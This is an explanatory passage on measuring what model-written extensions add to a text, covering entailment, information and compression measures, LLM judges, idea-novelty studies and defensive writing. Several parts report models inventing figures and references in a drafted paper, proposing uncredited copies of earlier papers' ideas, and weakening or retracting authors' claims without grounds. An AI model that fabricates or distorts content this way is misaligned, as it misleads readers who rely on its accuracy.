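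Small changes that reverse or inflate a claim cause the opposite problem. "Drug D has no effect in people over 65" is nearly identical to the supplied sentence about the 40 older people, so a similarity score would classify it as a restatement. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the inflated claim may well be closer to the source than an accurate paraphrase.

### Entailment, claim by claim

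Entailment can tell those two sentences apart. A language model splits the extension into claims, and an entailment test checks each one against the supplied text. If $C_E$ is the set of claims in the extension, the share of new claims is

$$\frac{|\{c \in C_E : T \not\models c\}|}{|C_E|}$$

The 360-minute paraphrase now correctly adds nothing, and the inflated claim about older people correctly counts as new.

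The closest existing tool, *NovAScore* (Ai, Gong and colleagues, 2024), is for news. It uses GPT-4o to extract claims from an article, then retrieves the most similar claims from earlier articles. The paper compares three ways of deciding whether a claim is new. The first applies a threshold to cosine similarity, the second tests whether the retrieved claims entail the new one, and the third writes questions that the new claim answers and checks whether the retrieved claims can answer them too. Two annotators labelled the claims in 32 articles and settled their disagreements. Accuracy against those labels was 0.83 for similarity, 0.94 for entailment and 0.91 for questions. The entailment method's F1, which gives the rarer label equal weight, was lower at 0.84, so the method did less well on that label.

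To score a whole document, Ai and colleagues average over its $n$ claims and give important claims more weight:

$$\text{NovAScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\big(w_s S_i + w_{ns}(1 - S_i)\big)$$

$N_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is new and 0 if not. $S_i$ is 1 if the claim also appears in a summary of the document, which is used as a proxy for the claim's importance. Important claims have a weight $w_s$ of 1. The weight $w_{ns}$ for other claims depends on how many claims are important. With the settings used for one collection, $w_{ns}$ is 0.7 when half of the claims are important.

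This score does not depend on whether a claim is true. An extension of the drug D text that contains only the derived consequence, that the difference is 15 percentage points, scores 0 because the text entails it. An extension that contains only the invented explanation about the ageing liver scores 1, the maximum. This flaw is tolerable for news, because a reader can usually assume that a published article reports something that happened. It is more serious when a model extends a text, because invention is one of the main things to look for.

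The zero for the derived consequence is a separate problem, and a better entailment test makes it worse. A weak test may fail to do the subtraction and count the 15 points as new, while a strong one does the subtraction and gives no credit. One remedy is to run the test twice, once against each claim in the supplied text separately and once against the claims combined. A restatement follows from a single claim, while a derived consequence usually needs several. Ai and colleagues join the retrieved claims into one premise before testing, so their method can't make this distinction.

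### Information measures

Information measures use probability in place of a yes-or-no test. Perplexity is a standard way to express how hard a text is for a model to predict. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens it is $P(x)^{-1/N}$, so a lower perplexity means a more predictable text. Chen and colleagues use it in a measure of how informative an expansion is:

$$\text{Info-Gain} = \frac{\text{Inherent-PPL}}{\text{Infill-PPL}} \times \text{Diff-Distinct}$$

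Inherent-PPL is the perplexity of the source sentence by itself. Infill-PPL is its perplexity when the model is given the added phrases and must fill in the source around them. Diff-Distinct, a penalty for copying, is the share of distinct n-grams in the additions that don't occur in the source, averaged over n-gram lengths of one to four words.

In the basketball example, the informative additions mention tennis and call the speaker a huge fan, which makes it much easier to guess that the missing words are about a favourite sport. The trivial additions, "I'm sure that" and "as you know", fit around almost any sentence, so they leave the source about as hard to guess as before. Info-Gain correlated fairly well with human ratings of informativeness (0.78).

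It helps to see what the ratio measures. Write $a$ for the additions. Leaving aside details of how the model formats the two tasks,

$$\frac{\text{Inherent-PPL}}{\text{Infill-PPL}} = \left(\frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x)}\right)^{1/N} = \left(\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)}\right)^{1/N}$$

The second step applies Bayes' rule. The score for the additions is the ratio of their probability given this source to their probability in general. It measures how specific the additions are to the text, which distinguishes an interpretation from empty commentary. The sentence about a complex interplay should score poorly because it is nearly as likely after any other trial.

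But an invented claim can be just as specific. The liver sentence names drug D, older people and a failure, so it should make the supplied text easy to reconstruct. A thorough paraphrase should score even better, because it contains nearly everything in the source and Diff-Distinct penalises only copied wording.

Chen and colleagues did not report Info-Gain scores for ChatGPT, because the measure works only if the source words stay intact and in order. They told the model to preserve the text, but it did so in only 2.4% of the English cases. An extension added after the supplied text avoids this problem, but the human ratings cover only phrases inserted into sentences.

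Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words*", also measured how much of an original text can be recovered from what comes after it, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a high value. They collected 179 comments from Reddit forums about Star Wars, Star Trek and dogs, with 4,045 human replies, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 537 replies in the style of a forum member. For each word $i$ in the original comment $x$, they found the word in the reply $y$ that was closest in meaning and converted the distance into a probability $P_i$ that the reply expresses the same idea. They then calculated

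$$H(x; y) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

A low value is supposed to mean that a reader could recover most of the comment from the reply. After adjusting for the forum, the commenter and other factors, ChatGPT's replies scored 2.71 bits lower than the human ones. Rosen and Dale conclude that people move away from the ideas in a comment more than ChatGPT does, and attribute this to people having a purpose in replying. They also mention a more mundane explanation, that people with nothing to add can just vote on a comment, so the human replies come from those who had something to say.

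*Synthetic Text Is Boring*, a web page about a later student project, says ChatGPT's text contains "less new information". The measurement doesn't establish this, because a reply can cover every idea in a comment and still add new ones. The reported controls also include the length of the original comment but not of the reply, and a longer reply has more words that might be a close match. If ChatGPT wrote longer replies than people did, that alone could have lowered its scores. Another weakness of the formula is that $-P \log P$ shrinks towards zero for very small $P$ as well as for $P$ near 1, so it falls with better matches only when $P$ is above about 0.37.

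Chen and colleagues rate an addition higher when the supplied text is easy to recover from it, while Rosen and Dale rate it lower. Both can be right, since both interpretations and paraphrases can make the supplied text easy to recover. A measure of recoverability therefore needs a separate test of whether the addition's claims are new.

Compression is a cruder information measure that needs no language model. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings of characters with references to earlier ones. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, define the compression ratio of a text $x$ as

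$$R(x) = \frac{C(x)}{|x|}$$

where $|x|$ is its size in bytes and $C(x)$ its size after compression. A lower ratio means more repetition. They compared human continuations of human-written texts with continuations by six models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families. As they added sentences one at a time, the ratio for human text levelled off. The ratio for model text kept falling after about 20 sentences, so the longer the models wrote, the more regular their text became.

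The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Pages from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a model rewrites and expands from Wikipedia, were more compressible than the originals, but the gap narrowed in very long pages. Short posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, were slightly less compressible than human posts on Reddit.

Hadad and colleagues also define a conditional version that suits extensions well. With $x$ as the supplied text and $y$ as the extension, it is

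$$\frac{C(xy) - C(x)}{|y|}$$

where $xy$ is the two texts joined together. They applied it to the two halves of a document. If $y$ copies $x$ exactly, it costs almost nothing to store, so this is a good detector of copying. But gzip can't recognise a paraphrase, and an invented percentage takes as much space as a real one. In the same study, random sequences of words were the hardest texts to compress. Hadad and colleagues themselves warn against treating compression as a measure of meaning or truth. The result on length suggests that models reuse patterns of wording as they go on, which may or may not mean that they repeat claims. To find out how much of Bob's four paragraphs is padding, one would have to compress the claims.

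### A human continuation for comparison

Even a perfect count of new claims would be hard to interpret without a baseline. If 30% of the claims in an extension are new, for example, we can't tell whether that is low until we have something to compare it with. One way to get a baseline is to give the model the opening of a real article, let it write the rest, and compare the share of new claims in its version with the share in the human author's.

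Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, did this on a large scale with Llama and Mistral models. They had the models complete Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words and news articles from the first 180, then compared the results with the human texts on sentence length, readability and several measures of grammatical structure. In most cases the models' texts varied less than the human ones and had fewer extreme values. The study didn't count claims, but the same design would work for that.

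However, similarity to the document's real remainder is a poor measure of a continuation. A model given the opening of a biography can't work out where the subject went in 1962, so it can only recall the fact from training, leave it out or make something up. Low overlap with the original therefore doesn't mean that the model failed, and high overlap may mean that it memorised the article. It would be more useful to compare how much of the original and of the model's continuation falls into categories such as restatement, interpretation and unsupported addition. This works best with documents whose second half consists of reasoning about the first, and using documents published after the model was trained reduces the risk of memorisation.

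Differences in length also affect the measurement. Llama-2-70B's Wikipedia articles averaged 821 words, compared with 442 for the originals. A count of new claims would favour the model for writing more, while a percentage would penalise it for adding padding to the same number of good points. Reporting both the count and the rate per 100 words avoids choosing between them.

### Labels for claims

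None of these measures shows what kind of claim an extension adds. Duarte and colleagues do classify claims, because they want to compare reviewers' judgements without the summaries that most reviews contain. Gemini-2.5-Flash splits each review into claims and puts each one under one of five labels:

- Factual restatement covers descriptions of what the paper does or finds.
- Evaluation covers judgements of strengths and weaknesses.
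- Constructive input covers suggestions for improvement.
- Clarification dialogue covers questions to the authors.
- Meta-commentary covers remarks on matters such as novelty, clarity, fit with the venue and whether to accept the paper.

Their worked example is a review of a paper on planning methods. They label "The authors select two variants of the Acrobot environment" as factual restatement and a sentence about the trade-off between a simple study and general conclusions as evaluation. This distinction is the most useful one for extensions, because if a model only describes the supplied text, nearly all its claims will be factual restatement.

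The other lines are less clear. Gemini-2.5-Flash labels a complaint in the same review about a missing definition as constructive input, though it could equally be an evaluation. More seriously, the evaluation label doesn't require any substance. It covers the claim that the study's simplifying assumptions "raise a range of questions", which would fit most reviews. It also doesn't separate correct criticisms from false ones.

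When models polished the human reviews under instructions not to change the content, the average number of claims per review went from 22.98 to 22.93. This suggests that the extractor doesn't mistake new wording for new claims, since that would probably have changed the count more. But similar counts don't prove that the claims were the same, and a detector could work well with these labels even if a human reader would have assigned different ones.

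### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text against written criteria, or a rubric. In principle, it can assess any quality a person could, including depth, but it is hard to know whether its scores are reliable. For instance, the two judges in Du and Tanaka-Ishii's study disagreed widely about the same texts.

Saakyan and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison with experts. They gave models the passages that the professional writers had read and asked them to pick out the expressions that the writers found original. They measured agreement with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which is higher when a model finds more of the experts' choices and adds fewer others. GPT-5, given some examples, scored about 41, compared with about 10 for a random baseline. The models did much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, where GPT-5 scored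 13.5, compared with 2.3 for random choice. A model used as a judge can therefore recognize some of what readers find fresh, but it is poor at noticing what's wrong, which is essential when the text may contain things a model made up.

The experts also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any judge could score. The paper reports agreement of 0.78 on originality, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of that agreement comes from the experts all leaving the same unremarkable expressions unmarked. Raters who each marked 7% of expressions at random would score about 0.74.

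On a separate set of passages, Saakyan and colleagues found that the judge's count of original expressions predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred, and did so slightly better than an index based on n-grams. But adding the count to that index improved the prediction too little to rule out chance. The judge's count of expressions that didn't fit had no relation to the experts' preferences.

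These results all concern phrases in fiction, so they can't show whether a judge recognises depth in an extension, which is a property of an argument. A judge asked how insightful a paragraph is might well reward the liver sentence for sounding like an explanation. Narrower questions are easier to check. A rubric could ask the judge to quote the result that a claim depends on, or to say which of two supplied texts a sentence goes with. If the judge can't tell, the sentence is probably empty. For the whole piece, the three-level scale of Bereiter and colleagues would make a better rubric than "depth" because it defines each level.

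### The six continuations scored

The table applies five of these measures to the six drug D continuations. The percentages come from exact counts. The other entries are predictions based on how each measure works, and software might give different results in borderline cases.

| Continuation | New word pairs | Similarity to the text | Entailed by the text? | Info-Gain | Sem-Detect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
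| Restatement | 67% | High | Yes | High | Factual restatement |
| Derived consequence | 89% | Fairly high | Yes | Fairly high | Factual restatement |
| Background addition | 100% | Moderate | No | Fairly low | None fits well |
| Interpretation | 89% | High | Disputed | High | Evaluation |
| Unsupported addition | 92% | High | No | High | Factual restatement or evaluation |
| Empty commentary | 100% | Moderate | Disputed | Low | Evaluation or meta-commentary |

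Counting word pairs ranks empty commentary equal to background and above interpretation. Similarity can't distinguish the restatement from the interpretation. Entailment groups the derived consequence with the restatement, and the liver sentence with the true remark about sleep and age. Info-Gain is the only measure that should reliably give the empty sentence a low score, but it rates the restatement as highly as the interpretation. The Sem-Detect labels identify the interpretation as more than a description, but a classifier could label the liver sentence as fact because it is worded like a finding.

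The interpretation and the liver sentence look alike in nearly every column. Both are specific to the trial, use new wording and go beyond what the text entails. To tell them apart, someone has to check what supports each claim.

### A combined protocol

Because the measures fail in different places, a combination can do better than any of them. A reasonable protocol would have four steps.

1. Extract the claims from the supplied text and the extension, keeping enough context for each claim to make sense alone.
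2. Test each claim in the extension for entailment, against single claims in the supplied text and then against the whole text. This identifies restatements and derived consequences. Anything that general knowledge entails without the text is background.
3. Check whether the supplied material and reliable knowledge support each remaining claim, and whether it would fit equally well after a different text. This separates interpretations from unsupported additions and empty commentary.
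4. Have an expert rate the importance of each supported new claim, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

Let $u_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is both new and supported, and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be its importance from 0 to 3. The value added is then

$$A = \sum_i u_i w_i$$

Suppose an expert scores the drug D interpretation 3, the derived consequence 2 and the remark about sleep and age 1. An extension containing all six sentences then has $A = 6$ and one unsupported addition. The unsupported addition should be counted separately, because if it were deducted from $A$, a model could offset an invented mechanism with a few good observations, which readers of a medical report would not accept.

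The protocol also needs a way to catch omissions, because a one-sided extension can consist entirely of sound claims. Before reading any extensions, the expert can list the points a good one should make. An extension that never mentions the older people would then lose credit. Finally, the expert should rate the whole piece on the three-level scale, because $A$ does not reflect the piece's main point.

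Researchers have validated only some of these parts. The best evidence is for extracting claims and testing whether they are new. Ai and colleagues report 94% accuracy on this, but they used a small set of news articles and did not separate derived consequences from restatements. Their scores for whole documents correlated moderately with human labels, at 0.63 in one public collection and 0.48 in another. The higher figure came with the importance weights switched off, so it doesn't show that the weights help. NovAScore does not check whether claims are supported. Benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding test whether a given document supports them, but an interpretation also draws on general knowledge, which is harder to check. Even professional writers barely agreed on which expressions were original, so at least two experts should rate each extension, and a study should report how often they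 disagree.

The studies described here also do not test the full protocol on extensions. Small errors could matter a great deal in such a test, because software with 94% accuracy would mislabel about two claims in an extension of 30, and the extension may contain only two interpretations. A person should therefore check every claim that the software labels as an interpretation or an unsupported addition, along with a sample of the restatements. This is still much less work than labelling everything by hand. A claim that passes every step adds something new to the supplied text, but ten other writers given the same text might all have made the same claim.

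## New to the supplied text, or new to anyone

A claim can be new compared with the supplied text, with what other writers or models would have said, or with everything already published. Suppose a model extends the drug D results by adding "Trials often include too few older people to show whether a drug works for them." The supplied text doesn't entail this, so an entailment test counts it as new. But most people who know about trials would say the same, and medical researchers have been publishing it for decades.

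The last two comparisons can give different results. An argument from a forgotten pamphlet is already published, though almost nobody would think of it. If drug D were real and its results came out this morning, nobody would yet have published a warning about its 40 older people, but ten models might all write one within hours.

Invented claims look new on all three comparisons, since a made-up side-effect rate of 13.7%, for example, is unlikely to appear anywhere else. Novelty is therefore valuable only when the claim is also supported.

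The comparison that matters depends on the reader. Someone expanding their own notes may be happy with any valid point missing from them. An editor with three machine-written reviews of one paper needs the reviews to differ from each other, and a scientist needs claims that are new to the field.

### What other writers would say

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on 195 questions from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature in which several invited writers answered the same question. The people wrote 1,039 short essays. Five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote essays on the same questions. Under the plain prompt, each model was given only the question and answered it as many times as there were human writers. The researchers then picked one representative main argument for each model.

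A further model judged which arguments substantially overlapped. On a test set of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. Suppose a group has $n$ arguments and argument $i$ overlaps with $d_i$ of the others. If a random sample of $m$ arguments includes $i$, the chance that it includes none of the matches is

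$$u_i = \frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

The average of $u_i$ over the whole group is the expected share of unique arguments in such a sample. With nine writers and samples of five, $u_i$ is 1 for an argument that no other writer shares, and 35/70, or one half, for an argument that one other writer shares.

By this measure, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models and two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Other human writers discussed the religious meaning of purification, or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. The gap was smaller in longer essays from the magazine *Boston Review*, where the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

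Two features of the design probably widen the gap. Editors who invite a panel have good reason to pick people who will disagree, so the human essays are likely to be more varied than those of nine people chosen at random. Keeping one representative argument per model also discards any variety among that model's repeated answers. The 3.4% therefore means that the typical answers of the five models nearly always overlap, though a model may sometimes give a different answer.

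Models varied their arguments more when the prompt asked for a whole set of essays with central claims as different as possible. The share of unique main arguments then ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. These figures measure variety within one model's set, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.4%. The share of human arguments that the models found is a better test. Each model typically found about half, and all five together found 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Between 40% and 52% of a model's varied arguments matched nothing any human writer had said. Some of those may be good, but the study didn't rate them.

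The third prompt is the closest to a request to extend a text. It contained one human writer's main argument, a short biography, a description of the writer's tone, and an instruction to write the essay. Kim and colleagues looked at the supporting points in 16 debates where several people and all five models shared a main argument.

| Essays compared | Supporting points that were unique |
|---|---|
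| People who share a main argument | 41.0% |
| Models given only the question | 9.1% |
| Models asked for varied essays | 22.9% |
| One model, given different writers' positions | 18.4% |
| Five models, given the same writer's position | 6.8% |

The last row suggests that a user who gives a thesis to a second model, hoping for new support, will mostly get the same points again. Some of this overlap is expected because all five models had the same biography and tone to work from. The result in the row above is harder to explain this way, because the biography and tone varied from essay to essay, as they do among people, and the share of unique points was still less than half the human figure. The models also tended to support their arguments with general considerations, such as the wider social cost of poor cybersecurity, while people more often named a specific case, such as Hurricane Sandy.

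### Fifty continuations in a row

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when models keep extending text that other models wrote. The researchers passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model received only the previous step's output and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to create an original text, or continue it. The six models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are all several generations old.

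The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if $s$ is 1, while every chain is expected to end at the same value if $s$ is 0. The strength of the pull towards a common end point is $1 - s$, and repeating the process leads to the value $I/(1-s)$.

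The instruction "continue" had the strongest pull and "rephrase" the weakest. On a scale from 0 to 1, "continue" exceeded "rephrase" by between 0.22 and 0.42 (a 95% interval) and "take inspiration" by between 0.08 and 0.28. In one example with GPT-3.5, the starting text is an angry message to a man who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings, the message still ends the friendship for the original reasons. After 50 rounds of "take inspiration", it has become a sermon on authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it is a eulogy for a dear friend whose "laughter and light" will be a beacon of hope.

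Part of the difference between the instructions comes from the design. A rephrased text has to preserve the original content, but a continuation doesn't, and after the first step no model in a "continue" chain received the original message. The anger's disappearance is therefore unsurprising. The more telling results are that chains with different beginnings drifted towards similar values, and that both looser instructions produced more positive text than rephrasing did. To check that freedom was responsible, Perez and colleagues kept the inspiration task and varied only how much change they asked for, from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, the pull towards similar values grew with the freedom allowed.

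Looser instructions let the text in these chains move further from its source, but different chains moved in similar directions, so the results weren't necessarily more original. However, the study measured general properties of the text rather than its claims, so two equally cheerful endings could still have had quite different content.

### Ideas that experts judged to be new

Comparing a text with everything published is the hardest of the three, because no reader knows the whole literature. The most careful attempts concern research ideas. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues used a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read papers on a topic and propose new projects. Experts who didn't know the source of each proposal rated the model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers.

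*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that the system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. When Gupta and Pruthi ran the same code with 500 ideas, 138 remained. Eight times as many attempts therefore gave only about 45% more distinct ideas, which suggests that the model kept repeating the same ones. The model also judged a tournament to select the best of the system's ideas, so the experts never saw typical ones.

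Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas held up in practice. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

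| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended up lower on all four, but none of those final differences is statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, not that the human ideas were better. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so results might differ in other fields.

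The fall in novelty is the odd one, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it any less new. But the second group of reviewers had more evidence. They saw a finished paper with results, while the first group had only a proposal and often assumed that the method would work. The researchers who did the work also changed about three details per project, mostly datasets, models and measures, but Si and colleagues conclude that these changes explain only a small part of the gap. A reader who finds an extension fresh and exciting is in much the same position as the first reviewers.

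Gupta and Pruthi asked whether the ideas were new at all. They gave 13 experts 50 machine-written documents, including 36 new proposals from Si's system, and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts judged that 18 of the 50 (36%) matched the methods of one or two earlier papers point by point, or took a significant part of their method from two or three. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50). In one, the model had proposed a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper. Si's team had published that proposal as one of four examples, and its original reviewers had not noticed the match.

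The experts had been told what to find, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the similarity score by at least two points out of five. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show that models borrow more than doctoral students do. It also doesn't establish whether the model copied the earlier paper or reinvented its idea, though this makes no difference to a reader who wants something new to the field.

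Software is little help with this check. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested several detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the match 88.8% of the time when given both the proposal and its source, but 51.3% of the time when it had to find the source through an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it was tried on. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate why searching is the hard part with an example of a paraphrased idea that scored as less similar to its original than some quite different ideas did.

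Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested newer models on a task more like extending a text. For each of 11,683 published papers, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired the paper, and asked for a new idea. A need to connect separate lines of work was the starting point for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1 to 64.2% of the ideas from nine models.

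The prompt may have caused some of this. It told the models to find gaps across the six abstracts they had read, so they would naturally look for links between the papers. The human researchers had no such instruction. Still, a single idea could look perfectly good. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies a problem, an automatic rater gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 2.60 and the human papers 2.56. A reader would have to read fifty of the models' ideas to see how many followed the same pattern. If many researchers rely on the same few models, that pattern could also narrow what the literature covers.

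### What models do by default and what they can do

All of these results describe what models wrote under particular prompts. Evidence from mathematics now rules out the strong form of the claim that language models can only rearrange what they have read.

Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test built from 68 of them, all still open as of August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems they tested, solved two of the 68 (3%). According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October 2026, and every solution was later than the training data of the models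 tested. Astra therefore could not have learned its two answers from a published solution.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online list of the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. His list had not included those solutions.

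Two out of 68 is a low score, but Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, and one real solution is enough to show that a model can produce something nobody had published. So a general inability to produce new content can't explain why a model only restates a text it was asked to extend. The result doesn't show how often Astra adds anything when a user types "expand this", because Epoch gave each model up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, far more than most people would spend on a paragraph.

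### Why success at proofs may not carry over to prose

A proof shows that a statement follows from its premises. Astra's two proofs are therefore evidence that it can reach distant consequences, but only indirect evidence that it can interpret a set of results.

A reliable checker also makes a weak generator much more useful. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds and that a model makes 300 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

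$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

and Lean will identify which one it is. Now suppose the attempts are interpretations, again with one good one in a hundred, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The share of accepted interpretations that are good is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.08$$

so 11 out of 12 of the interpretations that pass are bad. These rates are invented, but whatever the rates, further attempts don't improve the share of good ones among those that pass. The same difference affects training. A developer can reward a model automatically for a proof that Lean accepts, but a reward for good interpretation has to come from fallible people or models.

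The request is also clearer in mathematics. An open problem specifies exactly what would settle it, whereas "expand this" leaves the model to decide what is worth establishing. SiliconANGLE points out that even after a proof has been checked, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Interpreting prose mostly involves that second kind of judgement.

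The division isn't absolute, because parts of many interpretations can be checked. Anyone can recompute the interval for the 40 older people in the drug D trial, though no program can settle whether a 15-point benefit would be worth having. This suggests a way to separate what a model can do in prose from what it does by default. An experimenter could ask a model to continue a text, then ask it in a fresh conversation for 20 claims about the same text, each with the figure or sentence it rests on. The model would then discard any claims that failed a check. Experts would rate both outputs without knowing which request had produced each. If the claims included several sound interpretations missing from the continuation, the model was able to produce them but hadn't done so when simply asked to continue.

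## Drafting and rewriting scientific papers

Most of the judgements in a scientific paper that no program can settle belong in the discussion section. Authors report what happened in the results section, then use the discussion to explain what it means, why it happened and how widely it applies. In *Writing scientific manuscripts*, Faber (2017) draws on 11 years as editor-in-chief of two orthodontics journals and wants authors to interpret boldly in the discussion, explain why their findings differ from other people's, and admit the limits of their study. The most common mistake he saw was writing the discussion as a literature review, which gives readers background when they need interpretation.

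Authors may use models more for introductions and discussions than for methods and results. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates the share of AI-written sentences in papers from patterns of wording, and found a much lower share in methods and results sections. These patterns can't show whether a model interpreted the results or only tidied the English.

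### What the results leave out

Researchers know things that aren't in their results table. Those who ran the drug D trial may have tried a lower dose that did nothing, or noticed that their sleep trackers count lying still as sleep. They may suspect that many of the older people stopped taking the tablets, which would be another explanation for the missing effect.

Write $R$ for the results, $h_1$ for the explanation that the drug doesn't work in older people and $h_2$ for the explanation that they didn't take it. Bayes' rule gives

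$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid R)}{P(h_2 \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid h_1)}{P(R \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

If both explanations predict the same results, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the results don't change the odds. Counting the leftover tablets could change them, but only the researchers know whether anyone did. A model can usefully list both explanations, but if it picks one, it adds an unsupported claim, even if the guess is right.

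In *Can ChatGPT draft a research article?*, Macdonald, Adeloye and colleagues (2023) describe an early attempt to have a model write most of a paper. They simulated 100,000 health workers and a fictional vaccine that lowered the risk of hospitalisation. They then gave ChatGPT the main result, a hazard ratio of 0.48 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.86), which means vaccinated workers went to hospital at about half the rate of the others.

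ChatGPT's discussion repeated the ratio and the phrase "about half" from its abstract and results section. It didn't explain that the interval allows anything from a 14% to a 72% reduction. It warned that an observational study can't establish causality, an odd caution here because the researchers had programmed the vaccine to lower the risk.

The rest of the draft contained many new claims. The results section gave a median age of 40 and 2,500 hospitalisations, neither of which appears in the prompts printed in the article. The methods section restricted the study to people aged 18 or over, although the printed sample of the data includes an eight-year-old. Some of the references did not exist as cited. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a better model has no access to details the researchers haven't given it.

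### Claims that shrink under revision

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, tested current models on two tasks between 30 September and 8 October 2026. In the first, they asked each model to rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, one at a time, so that each paragraph "holds up under peer review". The model saw only the paragraph and a note of where in the paper it came from.

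For the second task, another model prepared evidence sheets for 16 of the papers. Each sheet listed the method, the set-up and every reported result, including unfavourable ones, but left out the authors' interpretations. The 12 models tested then wrote several paragraphs from the sheet alone, including a discussion paragraph. The prompt for this task didn't mention peer review. The models were eight GPT versions, two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

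A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled each sentence after comparing it with the material the writer had. Three labels counted as ungrounded qualifications. For drug D, the first would be a statement that the results don't establish something, such as "these results do not by themselves establish that drug D improves sleep". The second would be a doubt that the source doesn't raise, such as "the trackers may have been inaccurate", and the third a vague limit such as "in the evaluated setting". The main measure is

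$$R_U = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of sentences with an ungrounded qualification}}{\text{number of words}}$$

In the rewriting task, the labelling model also tracked each of the authors' claims. It marked a claim as softened if the rewrite weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite denied that the claim, as the authors stated it, was true or had been shown.

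| Writer | $R_U$, rewritten results analysis | $R_U$, rewritten discussion | Claims softened | Claims retracted | $R_U$, discussion from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% | 0.98 |
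| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% | 0.09 |

When GPT-6 Astra rewrote an analysis of results, it added more than one ungrounded qualification per 100 words. The authors' own paragraphs had about one per 2,500 words. Older GPT versions and the Claude models added hardly any.

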